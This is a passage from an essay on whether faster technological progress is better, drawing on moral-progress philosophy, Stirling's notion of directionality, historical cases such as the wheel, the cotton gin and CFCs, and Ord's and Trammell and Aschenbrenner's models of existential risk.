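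Without a destination, a series of improvements can stop short of the best outcome. A hiker in fog who always walks uphill will reach the top of some hill, but it may be a small one, and reaching a higher one would mean walking downhill first. If people's standards change as they go, the improvements can even lead in a circle. Suppose a city tears up its tram lines because drivers complain about congestion. It then widens the roads, and when residents complain about noise and fumes, it closes the centre to cars and lays tram lines again. Each step deals with the problem people have at the time. The city may have learned something, but a list of the problems it solved wouldn't show that.

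### Where the standard comes from

*V* is given in the model, but people disagree about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways to arrive at a standard when values differ. Philosophers developed all of them for moral progress, but they are also relevant to technology, because judging a technology requires a view of what matters and to whom.

One way is to begin with clear cases. Dale Jamieson argues that any plausible measure must count some changes as progress. His list, quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Morality's Progress*, includes the abolition of war and slavery, the reduction of poverty, the extension of liberty, and respect for animals and nature. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, can accept the list, and so can people who think mainly in terms of duties or virtues. Jamieson concedes that the list may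 reflect the bias of his own liberal culture, since a society that honours warriors or hierarchy would rank as backward.

Someone could test a value function for technology in the same way. If *V* scored the eradication of smallpox as a loss, almost everyone would reject *V* rather than change their opinion of smallpox. Clear cases like this rule out perverse functions, but many functions pass the test and still give different answers on most of the hard trade-offs. In the chemical region, people who weigh uncaught harm at three units and people who weigh it at one will agree that cleaner plants are better, but disagree about whether to build another plant.

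Kitcher instead thinks that a practice becomes a candidate for change when somebody resents it, and that a solution is justified if everyone affected would endorse it in an ideal discussion, with full information and mutual sympathy. Elizabeth Anderson expects less of actual discussion, because she thinks people with unaccountable power are often blind to the wrongs they do and better arguments rarely change that. British abolitionism and the American civil rights movement succeeded partly by making the old norms hard to sustain, which forced people to reflect.

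In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) asks how anyone can tell that a change of norms is an improvement without assuming their own views are right. She proposes examining how the change came about. If it resulted from a reduction in bias, or from trying out a new way of living and learning from the results, there is some reason to trust it. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) applies this to the end of slavery. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all had to experiment with systems of free labour, and the freed people contested the terms. She argues that such experiments are more likely to correct systematic moral bias when everyone affected can take part in designing and interpreting them.

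This is probably the most useful of these approaches for new technologies, whose effects nobody can foresee in detail, because it requires consulting the people affected and continuing to consult them. But it works poorly when those people cannot speak, and many of the people affected by a long-lasting technology have not been born. It also isn't entirely free of prior values. Anyone who insists that all those affected should take part already believes that they all count, and a defender of aristocracy would object to the procedure whatever its results.

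Moral realists hold that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks, so a realist can say that the right *V* is the true one. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, offers historical evidence for this view. He points to a long shift toward "liberal" values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for the dignity of the individual, and opposition to gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. No country in 1800 was a genuine democracy by modern standards, but about half were by the time he wrote. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country.

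Huemer thinks these changes are too quick for genetic evolution to explain, and too consistent across issues, centuries and countries to be random cultural drift. Scientific beliefs also varied widely between early societies and later converged, because people gradually discovered the truth. He proposes the same explanation for liberal values.

Huemer argues persuasively that separate explanations for each reform would make their agreement look like a coincidence, but a single common cause would avoid this problem. If growing wealth, literacy and trade made people more liberal in general, the reforms would come together whether or not liberalism was true. Huemer replies to one version of this explanation, in which a gene makes people liberal once they or their societies are prosperous, but culture could link prosperity to liberalism without such a gene. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues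 that cultural evolution explains the origins of modern moral improvement and that realism does not. Even if Huemer is right, he describes liberalism as a broad orientation and not a precise theory. It rules out slavery, but it doesn't settle how much illness the chemical region should accept for cheaper fertiliser.

### What rival standards can agree on

People can often judge a step without settling which standard is right. Suppose a second observer of the chemical region thinks the first exaggerates the danger, and gives uncaught harm a weight of one instead of three. This observer's value function is c − c(1 − s), which simplifies to cs, and its gradient at the starting point of c = 1 and s = 0.5 is (0.5, 1). The table gives both observers' estimates for some steps of equal length.

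| Step from c = 1, s = 0.5 | Harm has weight 3 | Harm has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output up 0.10 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Output up 0.08, safeguards up 0.06 | +0.14 | +0.10 |
| Safeguards up 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Output up 0.08, safeguards down 0.06 | −0.22 | −0.02 |

They disagree only about expanding output by itself. Both welcome any small step in which output grows and safeguards rise by more than a sixth as much. Any two observers will agree that some directions are improvements, unless their gradients are exactly opposite.

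With a third person, there may be no direction that satisfies everyone, for example if the three gradients point to the corners of an equilateral triangle. Adding another dimension can sometimes restore agreement. For instance, a fishing village that opposes a new chemical plant might accept it if it came with a new harbour.

The two observers can also agree that a step is an improvement without agreeing that it is the best one available. The observer who weighs harm at three would much rather put the whole effort into filters, while the other rates that option and the split step about equally. Stirling emphasises that a society cannot follow every workable path, that each looks preferable under different values or interests, and that taking one can crowd out others. He therefore wants experts to give "plural and conditional" advice that sets out which conclusions follow from which assumptions,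 as the table does on a very small scale.

### Directing, direction and directionality

Stirling's three meanings of direction fit the model fairly well. *Directing* innovation means driving it along a path already chosen, by seeking the money, skills and public acceptance that a favoured technology needs to overcome resistance. In the model, this lengthens *v* without turning it. The *direction* of innovation is the way *v* points, and people concerned with it steer towards some possible paths and away from others. *Directionality* is the fact that many directions are open to *v* at once and that people have different standards for choosing among them.

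In a University of Stavanger podcast (2026), Stirling gives practical examples of choices about direction. One is whether farming research should go towards biotechnology or ecological methods. Another is in energy, where a country committed to carbon-free power can still choose between nuclear, large centralised renewables and small distributed ones.

Stirling complains that scholars of innovation mostly discuss directing, even when they say "direction" or "directionality". For example, the "roadmaps" that governments and industries publish nearly always show one road, whereas an ordinary road map shows many. Phrases such as "the transition" also imply a single path, as does talk of countries catching up or falling behind, which makes sense only if they are all on the same track. Stirling thinks that governments and scholars should take a wider view than a drug company, which he doesn't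 blame for ignoring preventive health measures that it could never fit into a business model.

Stirling attributes the neglect of alternatives to "colonial modernity", his name for the worldwide order that grew out of colonisation, in which he includes capitalism, state communism and fascism. The interviewers raised a common objection, that the term is too broad to explain anything and is more a political diagnosis than a tool of analysis. He replied that values run through every academic framework and that the real danger is denying it. People who argue for a single direction pass as neutral, he said, while anyone who mentions others gets called political. "I think I'm less political," he added, because he is open to more possibilities. Nearly every country has signed up to the United Nations goal of transforming the world, and he thinks there should be a word for what they want to transform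 it from, though he said he didn't mind if people chose a different one.

Stirling is right that declining to choose is not neutral in its effects. If nobody steers, *v* keeps pointing wherever the most powerful interests have pointed it, which may be a good direction or a bad one. But that doesn't make every part of an analysis equally political. Once someone has stated their *V*, people with different politics will calculate the same gradient from it.

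His reply also largely fails to answer the complaint about breadth. France came to rely on nuclear power while Denmark turned to wind, but both countries belong to colonial modernity as he defines it, so it cannot explain why they differ. Stirling's other explanation, that established interests in each field defend the path they profit from, is more useful here because researchers can check which companies and ministries favoured which path and what they did to support it. That explanation and the distinction between the three meanings would hold even if colonial modernity explained nothing.

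## How context changes the value of the same advance

In the chemical region, more output did harm while the plants caught half their waste and did good once they caught four-fifths of it. In historical cases, it is harder to isolate the effect of one circumstance because many change together. But the same device has often been used in different settings, and comparing them can show what mattered. In different cases, the outcome depended on whether a defence was ready, whether the things the device needed were already there, who controlled it, or how long people had to adjust to it.

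### Order of arrival

On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the Allied trenches. The soldiers there had no gas masks, and many fled. By 1917 both sides had respirators that dealt well with chlorine, so the same attack would have achieved much less. But German guns began to fire mustard gas that year, and because it burns the skin, a mask alone was no longer enough.

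In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general principle about the order in which technologies should arrive, which Nielsen (2024) examines closely in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*. Bostrom wanted defences in place before offensive capabilities reach many independent powers, because a secret or technology that many people share is extremely hard to stop from spreading further. On this view, an advance that helps offence and defence equally is neutral for security, though it may do good in other ways. Nielsen adds that a monopoly can delay the spread. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to copy them. Defenders could use such a delay to prepare.

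Stating the principle is easier than working out the best order. In 2002, Bostrom thought that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, should come before advanced nanotechnology. Superintelligence could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive self-copying machines and the defences against them, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen objects that if superintelligence helped attackers more than defenders, having it first would make things worse. He also suspects that few people today would see work on superintelligence as a way to reduce risk, and wonders how much such judgements depend on which danger people are talking about at the time.

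### Missing complements

Economists call one thing a complement of another if the first makes the second more useful, as petrol does for a car. An advance that arrives without its complements may be worth very little.

Even wheeled vehicles have fallen out of use. People probably first built them in the Middle East, which was full of carts and chariots in ancient times. *Why They Lost The Wheel* (Bulliet, 1973) describes how these vehicles disappeared during roughly the first five centuries AD, although potters kept their wheels and Syrian farmers their waterwheels. Carts and other wheeled vehicles did not return to most of the region until after 1800, according to Columbia News' *Professor's Freewheeling Investigation of Wheels*.

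Pack camels replaced wagons in the region. Camels were stronger than oxen, but nobody there had a harness that could hitch one to a wagon, so people loaded 300 to 500 pounds on the animal's back instead. Camels also ate desert plants that had no other use, and their saddles needed little wood, which was scarce. Bulliet calculates from a price edict of the Roman emperor Diocletian that camel transport was about 20 percent cheaper than wagon transport. In Central Asia, where people had a much better wagon harness, wagons remained in use outside the deserts. The harness wasn't the only difference, since the Turkish tribes there had never bred camels intensively, but the comparison shows that the value of the wheel can depend heavily on the harness available.

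The camel had also lacked complements, including military power for the nomads who bred it. Bulliet thinks it was the better carrier in theory for centuries before it won out. But the settled empires fortified their desert frontiers against the nomads, and merchants from the settled lands ran the caravan trade. The nomads could bring their camels in among the farms and rent them out only after they had developed a better saddle for fighting and taken up the long lance.

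Bulliet rejects the common explanation that carts disappeared because of bad roads. He argues that people build roads for wheels, not the other way round, and that the Turks drove carts across the steppe without roads. *books* (2012), a review of two histories of technology, gives terrain and infrastructure more weight. It reports that the Aztecs made wheeled toys but no carts, which was sensible in rough country without draught animals. The two accounts are compatible, since a cart depends much less on roads on a dry plain than on a broken hillside.

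Over the centuries, Middle Eastern cities came to suit camels and pedestrians. Some streets had steps in the middle, or narrowed suddenly from eight feet to two. Even an excellent European cart would have been of little use to a trader there. The streets had developed this way because of an earlier choice to use camels for transport.

### Control and use

Eli Whitney's cotton gin, from the 1790s, separated cotton fibre from its seeds far faster than people could by hand. It saved tedious work, but in the American South the workers were enslaved by the planters who profited from the gin. Cheaper cleaning made it profitable to plant more cotton and to force more people to grow and pick it.

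The historian Robert Friedel, whose book EPPC (2007) reviewed, argues that foreign demand and an attachment to plantation farming had drawn Southerners to cotton before the gin appeared, and that Whitney improved an existing mechanism. He therefore considers it an oversimplification to say, as schoolbooks sometimes do, that the gin created the cotton South and so entrenched slavery. His account shifts importance from the gin to its setting, because the plantation system came first and determined who would benefit from the hours the machine saved. Farmers working their own land could have kept those hours.

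The people who control a technology can also shape its design before anyone uses it. Thomas Edison's first major project was automatic telegraphy, which would decode and print messages without skilled operators. According to a 1989 review in The New York Review of Books, Edison's main backer, Daniel Craig, hoped to monopolise the wire services, expected to cut labour costs to a quarter, and was delighted by the idea of machines that needed "No Intelligence". The reviewer points out that engineers design equipment for physicians and plumbers to make more use of their skill, and attributes the difference to the workers' status rather than to the laws of electricity.

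That argument is only partly convincing. Any machine that reads Morse code makes the skill of reading it less valuable, whoever owns the machine. But ownership affects who gets the savings, which could go to the owners as profit, to customers as cheaper telegrams, or to the operators as shorter hours.

### Pace of adaptation

The speed of a change can do harm even when the technology, its owners and the final result are the same. A trade with 40,000 workers, spread evenly over 40-year careers, would have 1,000 retirements a year. If machines took over the work gradually over 40 years, employers could stop hiring and nobody would have to lose a job. If the machines took over in ten years, only 10,000 workers would have retired, and the other 30,000 would have to find something else to do, many of them with a skill that nobody would pay for any more.

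Laws also take time. In the 1930s refrigerator makers began to replace toxic ammonia with CFCs, which seemed harmless. Families had no way to notice the damage, and chemists did not warn that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. Governments agreed to cut production in 1987. If the industry had grown more slowly and chemists had still discovered the danger in 1974, less gas would have escaped before anyone understood it.

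Nielsen contrasts harms of this kind with the history of the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop", in which the market rewards companies for reducing immediate and obvious risks to their customers. The loop works badly when the harm is slow, hard to measure or thinly spread, or when it falls on people who never bought the product. Leaded petrol, asbestos and DDT, like CFCs, were first sold as wonderful new products, with little oversight.

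The adaptation argument is therefore much stronger for CFCs than for jet aircraft, because a slower start for jets would mainly have delayed what people learned from flying them. But slower use of CFCs would have left some families with ammonia refrigerators for longer. It might also have delayed the discovery of the harm, because scientists would have had less of the gas to detect. The best remedy is often to look for harm sooner, which lets people keep the benefits of a fast start.

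David Manheim, who studies risks from new technologies, uses the adaptation argument to separate two activities that enthusiasts and opponents tend to lump together as progress. One is building more of what people already understand, such as housing, energy supply and transport links. The other is developing disruptive technologies, such as AI and synthetic biology. Manheim compares societies to players in a repeated game, who can learn to cooperate if the rules stay the same for long enough, but not if the payoffs keep changing in ways nobody foresaw. He would remove most barriers to building, but require something like collective consent before anyone advances the few most dangerous technologies. He doesn't want a medium speed for everything, because it would suit neither activity.

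Manheim admits that the boundary is gradual. The zip changed little beyond how people fasten their clothes, but the car also changed courtship, because it let young couples get away from neighbours who knew their parents. The distinction is still useful, because familiar products usually come with inspectors, insurance and experienced users. But familiarity is only a rough sign of safety. Each new coal power station is much like the last, yet it adds to the carbon dioxide accumulating in the atmosphere.

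### Five contested technologies

Some people want to sort technologies into defensive and offensive ones and favour the defensive. Nielsen gives five examples that are hard to sort. In discussing them, Nielsen found well-informed people who thought the answer was obvious but disagreed about what it was.

A *second-strike force* is a nuclear arsenal that can survive an attack and hit back. It protects its owner, and perhaps everyone, by making a first attack suicidal, but it also lets one country devastate another. The most important question is whether the owner could, and would, use the same weapons to strike first. That depends on how easily the weapons can be adapted for a first strike, on the country's institutions and military doctrine, and on its relations with its rivals.

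Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" programme was meant to shield the United States from missiles. Suppose a shield stops 90 percent of the missiles that reach it, and a rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 100 get through, which is still a catastrophe. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 950 missiles on the ground, the rival can launch only 50, and five get through. An imperfect shield is therefore most useful to a country that shoots first, so many analysts feared that the programme would make an American first strike more likely, or provoke the Soviet Union into something rash. Whether a shield protects people or endangers them depends on whether its owner can destroy most of the other side's missiles first, and on whether the other side believes its owner can.

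Brain-computer interfaces connect a person's brain directly to a computer. Some people hope they will strengthen human thinking enough to keep up with future AI, while others expect companies or governments to use them to influence or dominate their users. The outcome depends on who controls the connection. Nielsen asks who owns the device, how centralised and secure the system is, and whether open-source versions exist, and thinks that choices made during development may settle much of this.

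Vaccines seem to be the clearest case of a protective technology, and Nielsen thinks they are protective on balance, but they can also help an attacker. A government planning to release a disease could vaccinate its own people first and deny the vaccine to everyone else. There are also disputed accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native peoples while relying on their own immunity. A vaccine should therefore be judged by whether everyone who may be exposed can get it.

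Geoengineering means deliberately changing the climate on a large scale, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might limit global warming, but Alan Robock, an expert on such particles, has warned that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon and the food supply of a large part of the world's population. Bostrom has warned against developing any form of it that would let individuals change the climate on their own. The technology's value therefore depends a great deal on whether one actor can go ahead without the consent of those who would suffer the side effects. Even if every government consented, a badly chosen scheme could still disrupt the monsoon.

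An engineer who examined only the missiles, the shield or the vaccine could not tell whether it made the world safer. That depends largely on political facts, which can change after the technology exists. For example, a new government may inherit an arsenal built for retaliation and adopt a different doctrine.

### How narrow are the limits?

The historian George Basalla took the dependence on setting much further in *The Evolution of Technology* (1989), which explains, without assuming that technology progresses, how new artefacts arise and how societies select them. In a passage quoted by The New York Review of Books, he writes that humankind is "constantly defining and redefining itself" as it selects artefacts, and that its goals change too. If so, a later technology can't simply be better than an earlier one at serving people's goals, because the goals were different. We could then speak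 of progress only toward one purpose, in one culture, over a period short enough for the purpose to stay the same.

In an extract reprinted by No Tech Magazine, Basalla argues that Western scholars exaggerated the importance of wheeled vehicles in the ancient Near East and underrated pack animals. The belief that everyone needs the wheel as much as fire is "of recent origin", he writes.

Of the three limits, the one on purpose is the easiest to defend. *Technical Systems and Technical Progress* reports the philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto's definition of technological progress as new tools performing their intended function more effectively. Without a common function, there is nothing to compare. The limits of time and culture are harder to defend, and Basalla's own argument includes a comparison that holds beyond them. He says that a camel can carry more than an ox, move faster and travel farther,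 on less food and water. A Roman merchant would have understood that comparison, as a reader today does. When people in different cultures share a purpose, they can compare ways of achieving it.

Anaesthesia is a harder case for Basalla. In 1846 the dentist William Morton publicly demonstrated ether in Boston. Until then, most patients had been awake while surgeons cut into them, which people in almost any culture or century would have been glad to avoid. European surgeons took up ether within months. Tucci notes in *Evolutionary Socioeconomics* that some innovations have eventually spread to almost every human society, though he regards this as the exception. Wide adoption alone is weak evidence of value, since tobacco also spread almost everywhere. Better evidence is that people who understand the alternative still choose anaesthesia for their own operations.

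Even the value of anaesthesia depended on other advances and on how well it was used. Ether let surgeons attempt longer and deeper operations, but many of those patients died of infection until Joseph Lister introduced antiseptic methods in the 1860s. An overdose could also kill, and in a badly run hospital these dangers could make a particular operation do more harm than good. But anaesthesia is valuable almost everywhere because it depends mainly on circumstances that hardly vary. People everywhere feel pain, and some of them need surgery. The value of an advance can therefore depend on context and still be positive in nearly every context likely to arise.

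At the other extreme from Basalla, *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* presents evolution, including that of technology and society, as clearly progressive over the longest term, because systems tend to become better adapted. It acknowledges that what is fit now may not be fit when circumstances change. The larger problem is that something can become better adapted without being good for people, as when a bacterium evolves resistance to antibiotics.

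### Does context leave any guidance?

If the value of every advance depends on its context, someone deciding whether to fund one may feel that the only answer is "it depends". Nielsen takes this worry seriously and asks whether "risk-reducing technology" is a clear enough category to be useful. One tempting response is to give up on long-range foresight and deal with problems only when they are imminent or well understood.

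But a value that depends on the setting can still support a decision. Suppose an advance would bring a gain of 1 in a good setting and a loss of 3 in a bad one. On average it is worth having if the chance of a good setting is above 75 percent, because at that point the expected gain and loss are both 0.75. If a safeguard cuts the loss to 0.5, a chance above one in three is enough. Both the estimate and the safeguard are things people can work on. (If the bad setting means ruin, averages are a poor guide, and the decision has to rest mainly on avoiding it.)

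Some advances do good in nearly every plausible setting, so nobody needs the calculation for them. Besides anaesthesia, aircraft safety engineering is a good example. Nielsen also mentions flame-retardant building materials, but these are a weaker example, since builders used asbestos for decades precisely because it doesn't burn. Aircraft safety is more dependable because engineers soon learn from a crash what they got wrong. There are probably fewer advances that are good almost everywhere than there seem to be, and the safest examples are those whose failures show up early.

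People can also revise their judgment of an advance when its context changes. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with varied outlooks, and more historical research into which technologies surprised everyone. Re-evaluation works well for a drug that a regulator can withdraw, but much less well for a recipe that anyone can copy once it is public, or for a harm that stays hidden for forty years.

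The best reply to the objection is that people can improve the context. If a vaccine's value depends on who can get it, a funder should next work on getting it to more people. Lister made ether more valuable by using antiseptics to make surgery safer. The improvement doesn't have to be a technology, either. Bostrom lists peace, international cooperation and traditions that help democracies prosper among the things that help in almost any scenario.

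The value of a remedy depends on its context too. Bostrom counted surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, partly because it makes rules easier to enforce, whereas Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Nielsen also warns that responding to technology with more technology shifts power towards the people who understand it. A remedy is also most valuable if it arrives in time, so the order in which technologies arrive matters here as well.

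These replies do not fully answer the objection. Nobody knows what setting a new technology with many possible uses will meet in twenty years, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the chance of a good setting is above or below 75 percent. Enthusiasts can imagine a future with strong safeguards, critics can imagine one without them, and each imagined setting will support the view of the person imagining it. Judging an advance by its context gives the firmest guidance about familiar advances with one main purpose, and the weakest about new and general ones, where people most want help. A rule that faster is better would give an answer even there, but only by assuming that the settings will mostly turn out well.

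## What happens if all progress comes sooner

One way to avoid having to predict a technology's setting is to imagine that next year's technologies arrive this year, along with next year's safeguards, laws, habits and moral ideas. Every advance then arrives in the same circumstances as it would have anyway, but a year earlier. In the vector model, society follows the same path and reaches each point sooner. If faster progress is generally better, it should be better in this case, where speed cannot upset the balance between capabilities.

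The philosopher Toby Ord examined this case, a *uniform advancement*, in the Forethought essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), and he gives the mathematics in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025). He uses "progress" as a neutral term that covers science, technology, the economy, institutions and values. Whether a uniform advancement does any good depends on what will eventually end human history.

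### Fixed ends and moving ends

Ord draws a curve whose height is how well things are going for humanity at each moment. The area under the curve is then the value of the whole future. If *q(t)* is the height *t* years from now and history ends at time *T*, the total is

V = ∫ q(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

An advance of *a* years shifts the curve to the left, so that people at time *t* enjoy the quality that would otherwise have come at *t + a*. This removes *a* years from the near end of the curve. The effect at the far end depends on what causes the curve to end.

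The end may have a date that nothing people do will change, such as the burning out of the sun or a collision with a large asteroid. In that case humanity gains a slice at the far end, since it gets further along the curve before time runs out:

change = ∫ q(t) dt from T to T + a, minus ∫ q(t) dt from 0 to a ≈ a × (q(T) − q(0))

A year at today's quality gives way to a year at the final quality, which could be far higher. But the end may instead come from humanity's own development, for example from a weapon so destructive and so easy to make that extinction soon follows its invention. If everything arrives a year sooner, so does the weapon. The near slice is lost and nothing replaces it:

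change = −∫ q(t) dt from 0 to a ≈ −a × q(0)

The Forethought essay compares having all progress come sooner to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

Suppose that quality rises in a straight line from 1 to 10 over 100 years, for a total of 550. Advancing all progress by one year removes a first year worth about 1. If the end date stays fixed, the advance also adds a final year worth about 10, which brings the total to 559. If the end comes a year sooner too, no year is added and the total is 549.

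The second result holds even though people at every date up to year 99 are better off than they would have been. Each of those years improves by 0.09, for a total gain of about 8.9. But year 100 no longer happens, and it would have been worth almost 10.

This arithmetic assumes that value adds up across time. That is true on many theories of value, including the view that only total happiness matters, but not if what matters is the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live.

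The gain from an advance also doesn't grow with the length of the future. If quality took 1,000 years to rise from 1 to 10, the total value would be 5,500, but a one-year advance with a fixed end would still add only 9. Removing a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction would add 55, compared with 5.5 in the short history. In a 2025 restatement on the forum page *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, Ord says pure advancements can compete with reducing existential risk if value grows exponentially right up to the end. With growth of 2 percent a year, a one-year advance adds about 2 percent of the value of the entire future. He thinks such growth is unlikely over the very long run.

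### Ends that move part of the way

The two cases are extremes. Suppose that an advance of *a* years brings the end forward by only a fraction *f* of that, because some of the dangers depend on technology and others on the calendar. People then skip *a* years at the start and travel (1 − f) × a further along the curve before history stops. For a small advance,

change ≈ a × [(1 − f) × q(T) − q(0)]

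This is positive only when *f* is below 1 − q(0)/q(T), which is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 in the illustration. The table shows the results for an advance of one year.

| What happens to the end | f | Total (550 without the advance) |
|---|---|---|
| It comes half a year later | −0.5 | 564 |
| It stays where it is | 0 | 559 |
| It comes half a year sooner | 0.5 | 554 |
| It comes 0.9 years sooner | 0.9 | 550 |
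| It comes a year sooner | 1 | 549 |
| It comes two years sooner | 2 | 539 |

The same ratio matters to someone who doesn't know which kind of end to expect. If the probability of a fixed end is *p*, and the end is otherwise fully moving, the expected change is about 10*p* − 1, so any *p* above 10 percent favours the advance. Someone who thinks the two endings equally likely should expect to gain about 4. Ord regards this as a promising way to rescue the case for progress, and on these numbers it is a strong one.

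But the 10 percent figure depends on the assumption that humanity's last year will be ten times as good as this one. If quality levels off at 1.25 times its present level, the advance helps only when *f* is below 0.2, that is, when a fixed end is more than 80 percent likely. If humanity goes into a long decline and its last year is worse than the present, an advance does harm even with a fixed end.

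A permanent increase in speed has a similar effect. Ord models it by compressing the whole curve rather than shifting it. In the illustration, going 1 percent faster forever adds about 4.5 if the end is fixed and subtracts about 5.4 if the end comes sooner too. In the second case, people pass through all the same levels of quality but spend less time at each. Ord suspects that many apparent speed-ups are advances, because somebody else would have made the same discovery later. Farming, for instance, began independently in at least five parts of the world.

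### What the argument leaves standing

Ord does not say that progress is bad or that stasis is better. He takes no position on which kind of end is more likely, calls himself "a natural optimist", and presents the argument as a gap that he hopes somebody will close. In the Forethought essay, he allows that progress may be better than stasis, and that if progress is fragile, people ought to protect it, even if it one day brings about humanity's end.

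The numbers partly support him. If quality stayed at 1 and history still lasted 100 years, the total would be 100, which is much worse than 549. But a society that stopped developing might never invent the thing that would have destroyed it, and if it then lasted more than 550 years, its total would be higher. So the moving-end model alone cannot rule out a very long pause. We would also need to know how dangerous it is to stay where we are.

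The argument also assumes that the present is worth having. If *q(0)* is negative, skipping a year of it is a gain even if the end comes sooner too. Most defenders of progress wouldn't want to rely on *q(0)* being negative, but some people who count animal welfare may find it plausible. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh, in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), reports an argument that total animal welfare on Earth may already be below zero, mostly because of suffering in the wild. If so, whether getting through such a period faster helps would depend on whether people at the end of it do anything for the animals.

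### Counting earlier years for more

A common first response is that Ord has left out the discount rate. One commenter on a Progress Forum page, *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, correctly makes this point. Economists usually give less weight to later benefits than to earlier ones, and the discount rate measures how much less.

Discounting easily reverses this conclusion. If *r* is the yearly discount rate and *D* is the discounted value of the future, a small advance of *a* years with a moving end changes *D* by about *a* × (*rD* − *q*(0)). The *rD* term reflects that everything that remains comes sooner and so is discounted less. In the illustration, a rate of 2 percent makes *D* about 177, and a one-year advance gains 2.5, whereas without discounting it loses 1. The advance breaks even at a rate of about 0.2 percent.

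Whether this is a good defence of speed depends on the reason for discounting. Economists discount money partly because people in the future will probably be richer and get less out of each extra dollar. That reason doesn't apply here, because the curve already measures how well people's lives go. Economists may also discount value itself, simply because they prefer good things to come sooner. The Forethought essay describes the result as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". The people in the moving-end history still have 549 units of good life instead of 550, and the discount rate makes this look like an improvement only by giving less weight to those who live later.

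Someone could accept that description and keep the discount rate without mathematical inconsistency, but the implications are hard to accept. Leigh points out in the Treasury lecture that at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, one life today outweighs 8 billion lives in 500 years. Ord cites evidence that people are in fact roughly indifferent to whether a benefit to somebody else comes early or late. An evaluation that counts only people who already exist, which Nick Bostrom has applied to the timing of advanced AI, can also favour speed, but this is a view about whose lives count and doesn't require discounting over time.

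Economists also discount later benefits because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. This is sensible, but it can't settle Ord's question, because the right survival probabilities depend on the answer. If the danger is from asteroids, each calendar year carries its own risk, so reaching the good years sooner is worth something. If the danger is from inventions, the risk moves forward with them.

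### Protection from natural dangers

Progress might also postpone the end, as in the first row of the table. People with better telescopes and rockets can find and deflect an asteroid, and Leigh says that better detection has already reduced the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord calls the idea "intriguing" but notes that there isn't much natural extinction risk to remove.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural dangers is below one in 870,000 a year. Complete protection from these dangers a year sooner would therefore save at most 1/870,000 of the future's value. If bringing progress forward otherwise loses one year at today's quality, the protection makes up for that loss only if the future is worth more than 870,000 such years.

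Someone who expects our descendants to flourish for millions of years can accept that bargain, but they should then give equal weight to small changes in other risks. If bringing all progress forward raised the chance that people destroy themselves by even one in 870,000, that would cancel the benefit. Many researchers think human activity poses a far greater danger than natural causes do, so the reply works only for someone who has already resolved their concerns about man-made risk.

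### Getting through danger faster

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and writer on AI, make the most developed argument that faster progress lowers man-made risk. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, they object that earlier economists compared growth with a perfectly safe standstill, but standing still isn't safe if any risky technology already exists.

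Their model starts with *state risk*, the danger of spending a year at a given level of technology. A world full of nuclear missiles runs some risk every year, even if nobody invents anything. Suppose the danger is 0.1 percent a year for the next 100 years of development and then disappears. Humanity has about a 90.5 percent chance of surviving. If it develops twice as fast, it spends only 50 years in danger, and its chance rises to about 95.1 percent.

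In general, with *A* for the level of technology and *δ(A)* for the yearly danger at that level, the risk adds up to

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

and the chance of survival is e^(−X). The speed of development, dA/dt, is underneath the danger in the formula, so going faster reduces the risk at every level. Stopping makes *X* infinite, because a constant danger repeated for ever is fatal in the end. The 2024 version makes this vivid by imagining a world sent back to 1924. It might be safer at first, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the last century again, and after enough repetitions one of them would go wrong.

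Ord had already remarked in his chapter that an advance that skips the coming year's risk might be worthwhile even when the end also comes sooner. Skipping one year with a 0.1 percent risk saves, in expectation, a thousandth of the future's value but loses a year at today's quality, so it is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 such years. It is easily worthwhile in a history of a million years, but not in the 550-unit history.

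All this assumes that the danger eventually fades towards zero. If it fades too slowly, catastrophe is certain at the present pace, but a large enough permanent acceleration can make survival possible. If it never fades towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner correctly say that acceleration then cannot make catastrophe more likely, but they acknowledge that it may shorten civilisation's life expectancy by bringing catastrophe sooner. They are asking whether a catastrophe ever happens, while Ord also cares when, and there is reason to object to hastening even a certain catastrophe.

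#### Why danger might fade

The 2025 version gives two reasons to hope that danger will fall. New technology may solve problems caused by older technology, and richer people are willing to pay more for safety because each further luxury means less to them and they have more to lose. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the intuition behind Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which growth makes each year riskier but brings forward the time when people are rich enough to make safety a high priority.

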